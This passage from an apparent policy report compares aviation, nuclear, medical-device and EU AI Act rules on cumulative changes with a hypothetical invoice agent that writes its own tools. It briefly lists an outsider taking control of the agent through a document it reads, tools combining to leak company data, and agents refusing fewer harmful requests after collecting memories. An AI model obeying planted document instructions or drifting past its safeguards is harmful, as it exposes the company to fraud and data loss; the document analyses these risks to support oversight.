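### Agents without a list of accidents

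A critic could object that the nuclear criteria depend on an agreed list of accidents, which agents lack. Reactor engineers have spent decades agreeing on which accidents to analyse, so they can recognise one of a different type. A general-purpose assistant may do tasks as different as booking travel and editing a company's website. Without a list to compare against, evaluators could say that every new tool creates a new type of accident, or that none does.

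An early edition of the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance on digital technology held that a malfunction could have a different result only if a safety analysis had already evaluated it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed, and its draft guidance stated that the absence of an earlier analysis does not rule out a different result. By the same reasoning, an AI developer who has never analysed data leaks can't use that omission to argue that a new upload tool changes nothing in the analysis.

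The safety arguments for some newer reactors also rely more on risk estimates than on a fixed set of accidents. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* notes that the criteria in 10 CFR 50.59 may not readily apply to these reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026), which offers another way to evaluate changes to them. But that approach requires a model of the plant's risks, and nobody has a model of comparable quality for a general-purpose agent.

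Part of the objection doesn't apply to the railway criteria, because they need no list. The assessor only has to think of the worst credible failure of the change. But for an assistant with access to someone's whole computer, the worst credible failure of almost any tool is very bad, so the criterion no longer separates one tool from another.

The better reply is to limit the deployment. The invoice agent has one job and a known set of permissions, so the company and its evaluators could agree on a list of accidents before it starts work:

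- Company data reaches an outsider.
- The company pays a forged invoice.
- The company pays a genuine invoice twice, or pays the wrong amount.
- An outsider takes control of the agent through a document it reads.

The company could check the list by going through each account, folder and system that the agent can use and writing down the worst thing it could do there. The list will still have gaps, as the lists for reactors do, but a tool that uses only existing permissions can't reach a system the company hasn't considered. The company would have to extend the list whenever it gave the agent a new permission. When staff opened the website account in March, for example, the company would have had to add the accidents that could happen on a supplier's website before the agent used tool 18.

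## Counting small changes together: the aviation rule

A company that judges each new tool separately can approve forty small changes and end up with an agent it would never have approved in one step. Changes to aircraft built up in a similar way over several decades, and in 2000 the FAA adopted the Changed Product Rule, which requires manufacturers to count relevant earlier changes together with the one they now want to make.

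### Why the FAA wrote the rule

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The design's certification basis is the set of safety standards it had to meet, each in a particular edition. Before the early 1940s, a manufacturer that wanted to offer a different engine had to apply for a new certificate and meet the current standards. When the FAA explained its new rule in the Federal Register (the US government's official journal), it called this a reasonable burden for the time because the standards changed little from year to year. Once the standards began to change quickly, a new certificate could mean meeting very different requirements, so the FAA's predecessor began to require one only for quite extensive changes.

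Manufacturers later introduced fewer completely new designs and instead amended the certificates of existing ones. Each model might differ little from the one before, but the newest differed considerably from the original. Some aircraft in production in 2000 had evolved from models certified 25 years earlier. The FAA did not consider these aircraft unsafe, because they had features that addressed most of the current standards, but their manufacturers had never had to show that they met all of those standards. The FAA later explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) that it made the rule because approved incremental changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product.

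### Minor, major, significant and substantial changes

The FAA's main guidance on the rule is *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016). It classifies changes by size, and the consequences differ greatly between classes.

| Class of change | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that matters for airworthiness | Automatically not significant |
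| Major but not significant | Any larger change that stays below the next threshold | The manufacturer may usually keep to the old standards |
| Significant | The aircraft becomes distinct from the version the manufacturer started with | The latest standards apply to the change and the areas it affects |
| Substantial | Most of the old evidence no longer applies to the aircraft | The manufacturer needs a new type certificate, and the whole aircraft must meet the latest standards |

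A change is automatically significant if it meets any one of three criteria, which the FAA applies to the aircraft as a whole:

- The aircraft does not keep its general configuration. Adding floats to a small aeroplane is an example.
- It does not keep its principles of construction, for instance because composites replace metal in the main structure.
- The assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. This happens when a manufacturer pressurises a cabin that was unpressurised before, or adds more passengers than the evidence on emergency exits covered.

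The criterion about assumptions is the easiest to apply to an agent. Tool 18 would meet it, because the January evaluators assumed that no tool could send a file outside the company.

"Significant" has a narrower meaning here than in the nuclear and railway rules. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that every major change complies with a set of standards, and whether the change is significant determines which edition applies. For the invoice agent, the equivalent question would be whether the evaluators can reuse January's forged invoices or need a newer set that includes tricks fraudsters have invented since. AI evaluations go out of date quickly, so this question deserves more attention than it usually gets.

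Even after a significant change, the manufacturer may keep an older standard for an affected part if the newer one would not materially improve safety or would be impractical. The FAA does not accept the cost of redoing drawings or compliance documents as a reason. It can also demand a newer standard for a change that is not significant if the old standards are inadequate. For example, a manufacturer that adds a flight-critical electronic display to an old aircraft must protect it against lightning, even if the aircraft's original standards did not cover this.

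To decide whether a change is substantial, the FAA considers whether engineers could still support the new design by arguing that it resembles the old one. Engineers can't do this if the earlier models and methods are no longer valid for the changed aircraft. On a small aeroplane, changing the number of engines or switching from all-metal to all-composite construction is a substantial change. A series of smaller changes can also add up to a substantial one.

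### Adding up weight increases

In an FAA example, a manufacturer wants to increase an aircraft's weight by 5%, having already increased it by 4% and 3% without updating the certification basis. The FAA adds the three increases together and judges the proposal as an increase of about 12%.

The figure is approximate because simply adding 4%, 3% and 5% is exact only if all three are percentages of the original weight. If each is a percentage of the weight at the time, the weight is multiplied by 1.04 × 1.03 × 1.05 ≈ 1.125, an increase of about 12.5%. The difference is unimportant here but grows with the number of changes. Ten successive increases of 5% add up to 50%, but they make the aircraft about 63% heavier.

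Only relevant changes count, by which the FAA means those whose effects accumulate, such as repeated increases in thrust, weight or fuselage length. Last year's new seat fabric doesn't make this year's weight increase any larger. (The railways' additionality criterion also looks back at recent changes, but involves no arithmetic.)

In 2012 the FAA amended the rule so that a manufacturer has to show compliance only for the change and the areas it affects. Read literally, the original text required this for the whole changed aircraft, though the narrower scope was already normal practice. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, objected that manufacturers might now have several changes judged one by one instead of by their total effect. The FAA replied that the objection confused two issues. A manufacturer needs new evidence only for the parts that a change affects, but it must still consider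 the whole aircraft and all previous relevant changes when deciding whether the change is significant.

An agent's operator could adopt the same division. It could limit new tests to the claims that a new tool affects, while judging the size of the change by everything the agent has gained since January. This would save most of the work of a full re-evaluation.

### When the count restarts

The count goes back to the last time the manufacturer upgraded the certification basis for the affected area. If the manufacturer in the example had brought the structure up to the latest standards after the increases of 4% and 3%, the FAA would judge the new proposal as a 5% increase. The FAA's approval of the two earlier increases did not restart the count, because the manufacturer had shown compliance only with the old standards.

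Upgrading one area of an aircraft does not restart the count of changes in another. The FAA describes an imaginary aircraft family in which the X-200 is derived from the X-100 and the X-300 from the X-200. A review of the X-300 shows that one requirement, on how much damage the structure can tolerate, is still in the edition that applied to the X-100. A manufacturer making a change to the X-300 that affects this requirement must examine the effects of both earlier steps, however modern the rest of the aircraft is.

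The *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), from a committee of mostly industry experts that advises the FAA, gives another example. A manufacturer adds a row of seats, which makes an aircraft 9% heavier. It then updates the cockpit displays, and later adds another 10% in weight. The manufacturer can name the version with the new displays as its starting point, but must still justify a weight increase of 19%, because it did not update the evidence about structure and handling when it changed the displays.

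A partial re-evaluation would work the same way for the invoice agent. If the company repeats the forged-invoice test in May and the agent passes, the count for the claim about fraudulent requests can restart from May. The count for the claim that data cannot leave still runs from January, so it includes both tools 18 and 23. The company therefore needs a separate evaluation date for each safety claim, because a single "last evaluated" date for the whole agent would not show which claim has the oldest evidence.

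A version number cannot replace these dates, because AI companies can name their products however they like. The FAA points out a similar problem in aviation, where manufacturers choose model names for business reasons, so aircraft with the same name can differ vastly while others with different names are nearly identical.

Removing a change doesn't necessarily undo it. If the manufacturer never established how to remove a modification and which standards apply afterwards, the removal may be a significant change. Similarly, deleting a tool that an agent's other tools depend on may be a significant change to the agent.

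### Which changes belong together

Manufacturers often make several changes at once, so the FAA has them sort the changes into groups of related changes, then judges the significance of each group separately. Changes are related if one can't exist without another or is a prerequisite for it. For example, a manufacturer might lengthen the fuselage to carry more passengers. The longer fuselage makes the aircraft heavier, so it may need more thrust. These changes form one group. If the manufacturer also modernises the cockpit, that is probably a separate change, because carrying more passengers doesn't require it.

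Grouping also stops manufacturers from splitting a large change into small applications. A manufacturer that plans to reach its goal in several steps should say so in the first application, and the FAA then judges the first step by the whole plan. If the FAA later discovers that an application is part of a sequence, it can reconsider its earlier decision. The FAA Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee likewise says that regulators should assess two modifications by other companies as one if they can only be installed together.

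This definition would put the invoice agent's tools 18 and 23 in different groups, because each works without the other and nobody planned a sequence. An assessor who only judged each group separately would miss how the ledger can leave the company.

Grouping tools by the safety claim they affect works better. Tools 18 and 23 then belong together because both affect whether data can leave, and tools 7 and 31 because both weaken the defences against a forged invoice. The aviation rule partly does this, because a manufacturer must account for earlier changes in the affected area whatever their purpose. But aircraft engineers know fairly well which changes affect the same structure. The company has to use change impact analysis to find which tools affect the same claim, and it will probably miss some connections.

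### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of an aircraft that evolved under an old certificate. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In 2017 the FAA certified the MAX by amending the type certificate that the first 737 received in 1967. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false readings from a single sensor on each activated MCAS, killing 346 people.

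The engines, the handling and the software were related changes under the rule. Boeing also expanded what the software could do during development. It first designed the software to move the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. In guidance that predates the certification, the FAA warns that changes made during a project may require re-examining the certification basis.

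A panel of aviation authorities from several countries reviewed the MAX's flight controls in 2019. It recommended that regulators assess how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. It also called for criteria to decide when an old design can no longer accommodate the safety improvements in newer standards.

It is hard to say whether a stricter rule would have prevented the accidents. To get a new type certificate, Boeing would have had to show that the whole aircraft met the standards of the day. But engineers can also make a completely new aircraft too dependent on one sensor, and they can be just as wrong about how quickly pilots will react. The FAA has treated these as separate problems. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* (*Aviation Week*) that the agency planned to revise the rule, issue new guidance on pilot reaction times, and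 create a process to make sure its engineers learn when manufacturers change their safety assessments. The case is strong evidence that a long series of amendments can make a design hard to oversee, but weaker evidence that the threshold for a new certificate was the main fault.

In 2020 the US Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 117, on changed aircraft, required the FAA to re-examine the assumptions behind amended type certificates. In April 2024 the agency set up the committee mentioned above to consider that section's requirements, along with the recommendations of an international group of regulators.

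### A fixed point of comparison

The committee found that the FAA's guidance was unclear, and in places contradictory, about which earlier version to use when deciding whether a change is substantial. The international regulators had proposed a fixed point called the reference type design, a version for which the manufacturer has shown that the entire aircraft complies, not just the latest changes. The manufacturer would first compare a change with the reference type design to see whether the change requires a new certificate. If not, it would compare the change with the baseline product, the version it is modifying, to see whether the change is significant, still counting relevant earlier changes.

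The committee also looked for a numerical threshold for a substantial change and concluded that no single number would work. Airbus increased the weight and thrust of its single-aisle airliners by about 30% without changing much beyond the length of the fuselage. Cessna increased the weight and thrust of one business jet by up to 87% and made its fuselage and wingspan about a fifth larger. Neither needed a substantially complete new investigation. A limit low enough to be meaningful for one aircraft could therefore be unreasonable for another.

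The committee recommended counting characteristics instead. A change to a large airliner would be substantial if it affected at least three of these five:

1. The main physical configuration or overall construction, such as the position of the wing.
2. The airframe's dimensions, for example a fuselage more than 40% longer or a wing area that changes by more than 30%.
3. The aircraft's systems, if accumulated changes extensively affect their architecture or critical parts of how the crew works with them.
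4. The principle by which the engines propel the aircraft.
5. Thrust or maximum take-off weight, if either changes by more than 45%.

Most of the committee's members come from the industry, and they did not much like having a separate reference type design. They worried that it would discourage manufacturers from improving their aircraft, since many models are already near or past the new threshold. They proposed letting such models grow by up to another 10% in characteristics like weight and wing area, and exempting changes that correct an unsafe condition.

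Manufacturers stand to gain from this argument, but it has some merit. If any further change to an old aircraft required a new certificate, a manufacturer might skip a safety improvement. Likewise, a company might leave a flawed tool in place if fixing it meant re-evaluating its whole agent.

In July 2026 the committee submitted an *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) with 27 further recommendations. The addendum still does not generally favour a reference type design, but it describes a compromise in which one certificate could have several reference designs. This would let a manufacturer move the fixed point forward as its aircraft evolve. Instead of passing a series of partial checks, the manufacturer would have to show that the whole aircraft meets the standards of a single date, without exceptions that let individual parts meet older standards.

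These are only recommendations, because the committee is purely advisory under the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026). The FAA had aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025, according to Broderick, but in July 2026 the committee was still making recommendations. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), last updated on 15 September, lists no proposal to revise the rule.

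The FAA proposed to carry out other parts of the 2020 Act in *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), and in June 2026 it proposed to modernise some of the standards for large airliners. But the existing approach to counting changes appears to remain in force.

### What an operator could add up

The invoice agent has no weight, but the company could track at least three quantities that tend to grow in small steps:

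- **Reach:** the data the agent can read and the places to which it can send or write something.
- **Unattended running time:** how long the agent works before a person looks at what it has done.
- **Spending authority:** the most money that one approval can release.

Unattended running time is the most like aircraft weight. Suppose staff checked the agent's work every two hours in January and have since lengthened the interval three times, by 25% each time. The interval is now 3.9 hours, which is 95% longer than in January, not the 75% found by adding the three increases. The company can avoid such errors by recording the January interval and comparing today's interval with it directly.

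Aviation offers some support for treating this as a serious change. The committee's 2026 addendum lists a smaller minimum flight crew and a move from manned to autonomous operation among the changes that could invalidate the assumptions behind a certificate. Both changes leave fewer people able to notice a mistake.

Spending authority is also easy to measure, but it can rise suddenly. Tool 31 raised the possible loss on one mistaken click from €10,000 to €500,000. The company can see a change that large without a cumulative count. A count is more useful for the smaller increases that follow, such as staff raising the limit for a single payment by a few per cent every month.

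Reach is harder to add up because its parts multiply. Suppose that in January the agent could read four stores of company data but had no way to send anything out. Tool 18 adds one outside destination, which creates four routes by which data could leave. Tool 23 adds the ledger as a fifth store, which makes five routes. If staff then open an account on a second website, that adds five more, for a total of ten. In January the same account would have added only four. The size of a step therefore depends on what the agent already has and on what each route carries, since a route for the ledger matters far more than one for order confirmations.

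The three quantities have no common unit either. Nobody can say how many hours of unattended work equal one new website account. The company could in principle convert all three into expected losses in euros, but it would need failure probabilities, and there is no agreed way to estimate them.

Engineers can add up the weight of small changes to an aircraft before deciding what the total means, although weight isn't a complete measure of those changes. A new tool doesn't add a fixed amount of capability that could be summed this way, because its effect depends on the model, the harness and the other tools.

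An agent's operator could borrow the committee's method of counting characteristics, which avoids the need for a common unit. The requirement of three out of five would be a poor choice for an agent, because it suits a decision about whether to start again with the whole aircraft. One new way to send data out of the company is enough to disprove the claim that data cannot leave, even if the agent's running time and spending authority have not changed.

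### The last version or the first

In an old puzzle, the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing its planks as they rotted, until none of the original wood was left. Philosophers still disagree about whether it was the same ship. An evaluator only needs to ask how much of the January evidence still applies to the agent, but faces a similar practical difficulty. Each repaired ship is almost identical to the one before, so someone who compares only consecutive versions never finds a point at which it became a different ship.

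Comparing an agent only with its previous version can let small losses add up. Suppose the January agent rejects 98% of forged invoices, and the company accepts a loss of up to two percentage points at each quarterly test. The agent could fall to 96%, 94%, 92% and then 90% within a year and pass every time. (Statistical errors would also accumulate over the repeated tests.) With a fixed minimum of 95%, the agent would fail the second test.

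Comparing only with the first version has drawbacks too. As the agent changes, there are eventually so many differences from the January version that it's hard to tell from the comparison which one caused a problem. The agent may also have taken on work that didn't exist in January, so there is no old result to compare. And if the count never restarted, every small tool the company added after a thorough test in June would still count as part of a large change.

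| Compare today's agent with | What this is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The previous version | Finding the tool that caused a new problem | A slow decline |
| The version that last passed a test of the same claim | Judging how far the current evidence still applies | Losses that the company accepted at earlier tests |
| The January version | Measuring the total change | The cause of the change, and risks from new kinds of work |

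The company could reasonably use all three, because the comparisons take little effort if it keeps copies of the earlier versions. It should compare whole agents rather than add up the effects of single tools, because tools 18 and 23 let the ledger leave only when used together. Comparing the April agent with either the March or the January version would reveal the new route.

The aviation rule also guards against lowering the standard whenever the count restarts. A manufacturer gets a new starting point by meeting the latest standards, which are usually stricter than the old ones. Likewise, if the invoice company's June agent rejects only 94% of forgeries, the company shouldn't be able to adopt that rate as its new baseline. It could restart the count for that claim only after the agent again reached the level the original safety case required, on a test at least as hard as January's.

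## Changes approved in advance

Under the rules described so far, a company assesses each change when someone wants to make it. The invoice agent wrote forty tools in about five months, so its company would have to do this roughly twice a week. The company could avoid much of this work by assessing the kinds of change it expects before the agent starts. A predetermined change is one the developer described, limited and assessed before deployment, so that making it later needs no new approval.

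US rules for medical devices and the EU's AI Act both allow predetermined changes. These provisions suit software that its manufacturer retrains periodically. Tools that an agent has yet to write are much harder to describe in advance.

### Change control plans for medical devices

Manufacturers of AI software for medical use want to retrain it as they collect more data. But a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another submission.

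Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe an earlier form of the plan with two parts, one on which changes to expect and one on how to make them safely. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance asks for three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes. It also states whether the software will make them automatically and whether every copy of the device will receive them.
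- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what they do in combination.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer has to consider the total effect of small changes before making the first one, which helps address the problem of them adding up.

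Every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A promise to "improve the algorithm" would be too vague. If a change fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance with a plan of this kind. The software shows nurses and other staff without specialist training how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart. A plan for such software could cover retraining on more scans, as long as each new version helped users get at least as many usable images. It could not cover a version that diagnosed heart disease, because diagnosis would be a different intended use.

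### A plan for the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice company had written a plan in January, using the FDA's three parts.

| Part of the plan | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The agent may write tools that read or summarise documents it can already open. They may not use new permissions or change how payments reach a reviewer. |
| Modification protocol | The company tests each tool on malicious files, then repeats the forged-invoice test with the tool in place. It discards the tool if the agent rejects fewer than 95% of forgeries. |
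| Impact assessment | Several such tools together could make the agent miss more forgeries, so the company also tests the whole tool store after every ten tools. |

This plan would cover tool 7, which summarises PDF documents, if the tool passed the tests. It would not cover tools 18 and 23, because each needs a new permission, or tool 31, because it changes how people review payments. The company could accept many minor tools itself and send these three to the evaluators.

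The first part is probably too loose for the FDA, because it names a kind of tool instead of specific changes. An assessor can work through a short list of planned changes and their combinations, since five changes can combine in only 31 ways. Forty tools can combine in about 1.1 trillion ways, and in January nobody knew what the forty would be. The company therefore has to rely on limits that hold whatever the tools do, such as a block on new permissions.

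### What the EU AI Act counts as a substantial modification

The AI Act places its most demanding requirements on high-risk AI systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and education, and AI in some products already covered by EU safety law. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must complete a conformity assessment before releasing it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

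CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank called the Centre on Regulation in Europe, explains the definition in Article 3(23). A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it has at least one of these effects:

1. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity.
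2. It modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification because they alter both the system's purpose and its risks.

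The smaller changes in CERRE's variations are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its job vacancies, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying model. CERRE points out that whether these changes need a new assessment depends partly on how broadly the provider defined the first one. A broad assessment takes more work at the start, but fewer later changes need a new one.

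A provider may not have to repeat every test in a new assessment. The Act's concept of substantial modification comes from EU product law, and the Commission's guide to that law says manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. The provider would need something like the change impact analysis described earlier to identify those aspects.

*Article 43* of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the provider must have assessed the changes, and describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

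This resembles the FDA's plan, but for most of the listed uses no outside body reviews it, because the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A provider with a vague plan might therefore learn that the plan is inadequate only when an authority investigates the system.

### Dates and missing guidance

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July to amend the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Machinery will instead get its own AI requirements under the machinery regulation, also by August 2028. The version of the omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, replaces the paragraph of Article 43 on products but not the one containing the exception for learning systems.

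Most high-risk systems on the market before these dates have to comply only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If a company releases a recruitment agent in November 2027 and the tools the agent makes for itself count as design changes, one significant tool could bring the whole agent under the Act. If those tools don't count, the agent could change for years without an assessment.

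The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, which *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists as planned. CERRE described them as still forthcoming in June 2026 and recommends that they list changes that do and do not qualify as substantial, as the guidance on medical devices does.

CERRE also wants most routine updates to stay outside the rules, so that providers aren't discouraged from improving their systems. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or gave input to the series that includes the report, though CERRE says its research is independent.) To keep small updates from adding up unnoticed, CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check of whether a series of them amounts to a substantial modification. This would bring the Act closer to the aviation rule but would add some cost for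 providers.

The invoice agent is probably not a high-risk system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents that process invoices as high-risk only if they also assess creditworthiness. But Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that developers could voluntarily adopt the Act's approach for systems that are not high-risk. The company could use that approach to decide what its own plan should contain.

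### Whether "the agent may write its own tools" is a predetermined change

The provider of a high-risk agent might hope to cover every future tool with one sentence in its first assessment. It could argue as follows:

1. If a system continues to learn, changes that its provider determined and assessed in advance are not substantial modifications.
2. An agent that keeps its own tools continues to learn.
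3. By stating at the start that the agent may write tools, the provider determined and assessed them in advance.
4. So no tool that the agent writes is a substantial modification.

Premise 1 follows the Act closely. Premise 2 is plausible, although adding tools doesn't change the model. Nannini and colleagues note that the Act's definition of an AI system mentions adaptiveness after deployment, which they take to include accumulating memories. But the recital's description of learning fits some tools better than others. Tool 7 changes how the invoice agent performs an existing function, whereas tool 18 lets it send files outside the company for the first time.

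Premise 3 is the weakest. As with the machinery regulation, an agent can be expected to write tools without anyone having assessed what those tools will do. CERRE also includes new external tools and data sources among changes that may affect compliance, so a general expectation of new tools is unlikely to be enough.

The provider could reply that other learning systems have the same problem, since nobody can list in advance each adjustment a system will make as it learns from its users' feedback. CERRE nevertheless thinks the exception may cover such learning, as long as the provider anticipated and assessed the changes in performance and the system stays within the limits of its risk assessment. On this reading, the provider must set the limits in advance but need not specify each adjustment.

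This reply is persuasive for tools too, but the limits have to cover more. A system that sorts patients into high and low priority will still do only that after a year of learning, whereas an agent's tools can produce new kinds of result. The agent's provider has to limit those results as well, with barriers outside the model such as the sandboxes described earlier.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift in their behaviour cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Such drift is a problem for premise 3, since a provider who can't tell how an agent has changed can't show that it stayed within the assessed limits. A developer could answer that a tightly bounded harness avoids the problem by recording every tool, blocking new permissions and letting staff restore an earlier version.

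These positions are compatible if the harness makes the drift traceable. Nannini and colleagues themselves want providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. But a complete record of an agent's tools may still reveal little about its behaviour. In the experiments described earlier, agents refused fewer harmful requests after collecting memories of ordinary work. Their operators could have logged every memory and still missed the change unless they tested for it.

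A bounded harness can therefore limit what an agent can do, but the provider also has to measure how the agent behaves. This fits the Act's wording, which requires the provider to determine in advance changes to both the system and its performance. The 95% minimum in the invoice company's plan is a limit on performance.

A provider that names the permitted kinds of tool, enforces limits on permissions and tests behaviour against fixed minimums could reasonably argue that tools within those limits are predetermined changes. This is only one interpretation of the text, and authorities might be stricter once the requirements apply.

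### An approved update that disrupts other systems

Even a change that stays within its plan can cause trouble elsewhere. CERRE imagines a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates each patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward after surgery. It raises the alarm sooner for high-risk patients than for low-risk ones, to limit the number of false alarms.
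- System D helps staff to allocate beds and decide whom to discharge, partly on the basis of C's estimates.

System A's provider recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The provider declared this kind of update in its change control plan, so the recalibration is probably not a substantial modification of A. But the vendors of B and C validated their systems with A's old scores.

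Suppose the update moves an 80-year-old patient from the high-risk to the low-risk group. System C will now raise the alarm only after the patient deteriorates further, and D may suggest an earlier discharge. The new rating could be more accurate and still lead to worse care, because C's vendor chose the looser alarm setting for the patients A used to rate low-risk. Nobody has modified C, and an assessment of A alone would not reveal the problem.

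The invoice agent's steps depend on one another in the same way, as tool 7's summaries showed. Unlike the hospital, the company controls the whole chain and can test all of it together. Its plan should require such a test even for tools within the agreed limits.

People also get used to how a system behaves. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for when users can't understand why an updated system gives a different output for the same input. They argue that permitted updates can cause this, and that telling users about every update would overload them. They propose telling each user only about changes that meet a threshold of relevance to that user.

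The people who review payments may have learned that the invoice agent marks most suspicious invoices. If a new tool makes it mark far fewer, they could wrongly assume an unmarked invoice is safe. The company should tell them about that change, even if its plan permits the tool. They don't need to hear about a tool that only makes the agent faster.

### When a changed system is legally a new one

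According to Recital 128, a system that has undergone one of the relevant changes should count as a new AI system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act therefore contains an implicit theory of when a system remains the same over time. The conformity assessment sets the baseline, monitoring shows whether the system still meets it, and a substantial modification legally ends the old system.

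To illustrate the difficulty, Ferrario describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and changes how the system explains its decisions. The hospital's own engineers make further changes without the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree.

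On Ferrario's account, a system stays the same if it keeps its function, the requirements that define proper functioning, and its level of performance against them. The triage system probably fails this test unless the provider had determined the changes in advance. The account explains well why stable accuracy isn't enough to show that a system is the same. But taken literally, it would also make the invoice agent a different system if the agent got better at spotting forgeries. A minimum level of performance for each requirement would be more practical.

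Copies of a system raise a related problem. The triage provider has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions, and Ferrario argues that the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. If twelve companies bought the invoice agent, each would soon have a different tool store. Evaluators could then learn little from one company's test results about tools that only another company's agent had written.

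General-purpose assistants pose a more basic difficulty. As CERRE points out, they usually have no initial conformity assessment that defines an intended purpose, so there is no assessed baseline to compare later versions with. If a company gives such an assistant to all its employees, personnel staff may first use it to summarise CVs and later to compare candidates. It is unclear when the assistant becomes a recruitment system under the Act, and this may happen without anyone having decided that it should.

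### Who is responsible when an agent changes itself

The Act gives most duties for a high-risk system to its provider and fewer to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk.

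| What happens | Who is responsible as provider |
|---|---|
| A high-risk agent writes a tool that its provider's plan covers | The original provider |
| Staff grant a high-risk agent a permission outside the plan, and its new tool substantially modifies the system | The deployer |
| A company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on a general-purpose assistant | The company |
| A general-purpose assistant starts ranking applicants as part of a broader task, without anyone intending it | Unclear |

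CERRE considers the Act poorly suited to the last case, because the rule assumes that somebody chose to change the system's purpose. One could argue that the original provider is responsible because it built an agent that can extend itself, or equally that the deployer is responsible because it connected the agent to its files and let it run.

A sensible rule would hold whoever controlled the agent's limits responsible for a change. If the agent stayed within the permissions and settings that its provider supplied, the provider was in the best position to prevent the change. If the agent needed access that the deployer added against the provider's instructions, the deployer should be responsible. The Act doesn't clearly adopt this rule, which would require a record of who granted each permission.

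When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The omnibus spelled out these duties and allowed fines for breaching them.

The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A company whose assistant comes to be used for recruitment might then have to carry out a conformity assessment without the original provider's help. A separate duty on suppliers of components has no such exemption, and CERRE says it is unclear which rule would prevail. But that duty doesn't cover most free and open-source tools, so a company that installs a public skill can't count on help from its author.

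The new provider would at least be unlikely to take on the separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, because writing tools does not retrain the model. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that the Commission expects few companies that modify a model to become its provider.

The original provider may also never learn that its agent has changed. CERRE finds no direct duty for companies to notify the original provider when they modify a system, and a provider with many customers can't easily monitor what each of them does. The contract could require the customer to report new permissions and any tools outside the plan. Without such reports, the provider might keep relying on an assessment that no longer describes the customer's agent.

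## Statistical tests for accepting each change

Under the plan sketched for the invoice agent, a new tool must pass a forged-invoice test before the company keeps it. A test that a change must pass to become part of the deployed agent is called an acceptance test. This one works reasonably well for a single tool, but the company would have run it about forty times by June. Over that many tests, some harmful tools will probably pass by luck, and the small losses that each test tolerates can add up.

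### Keeping whatever scores higher

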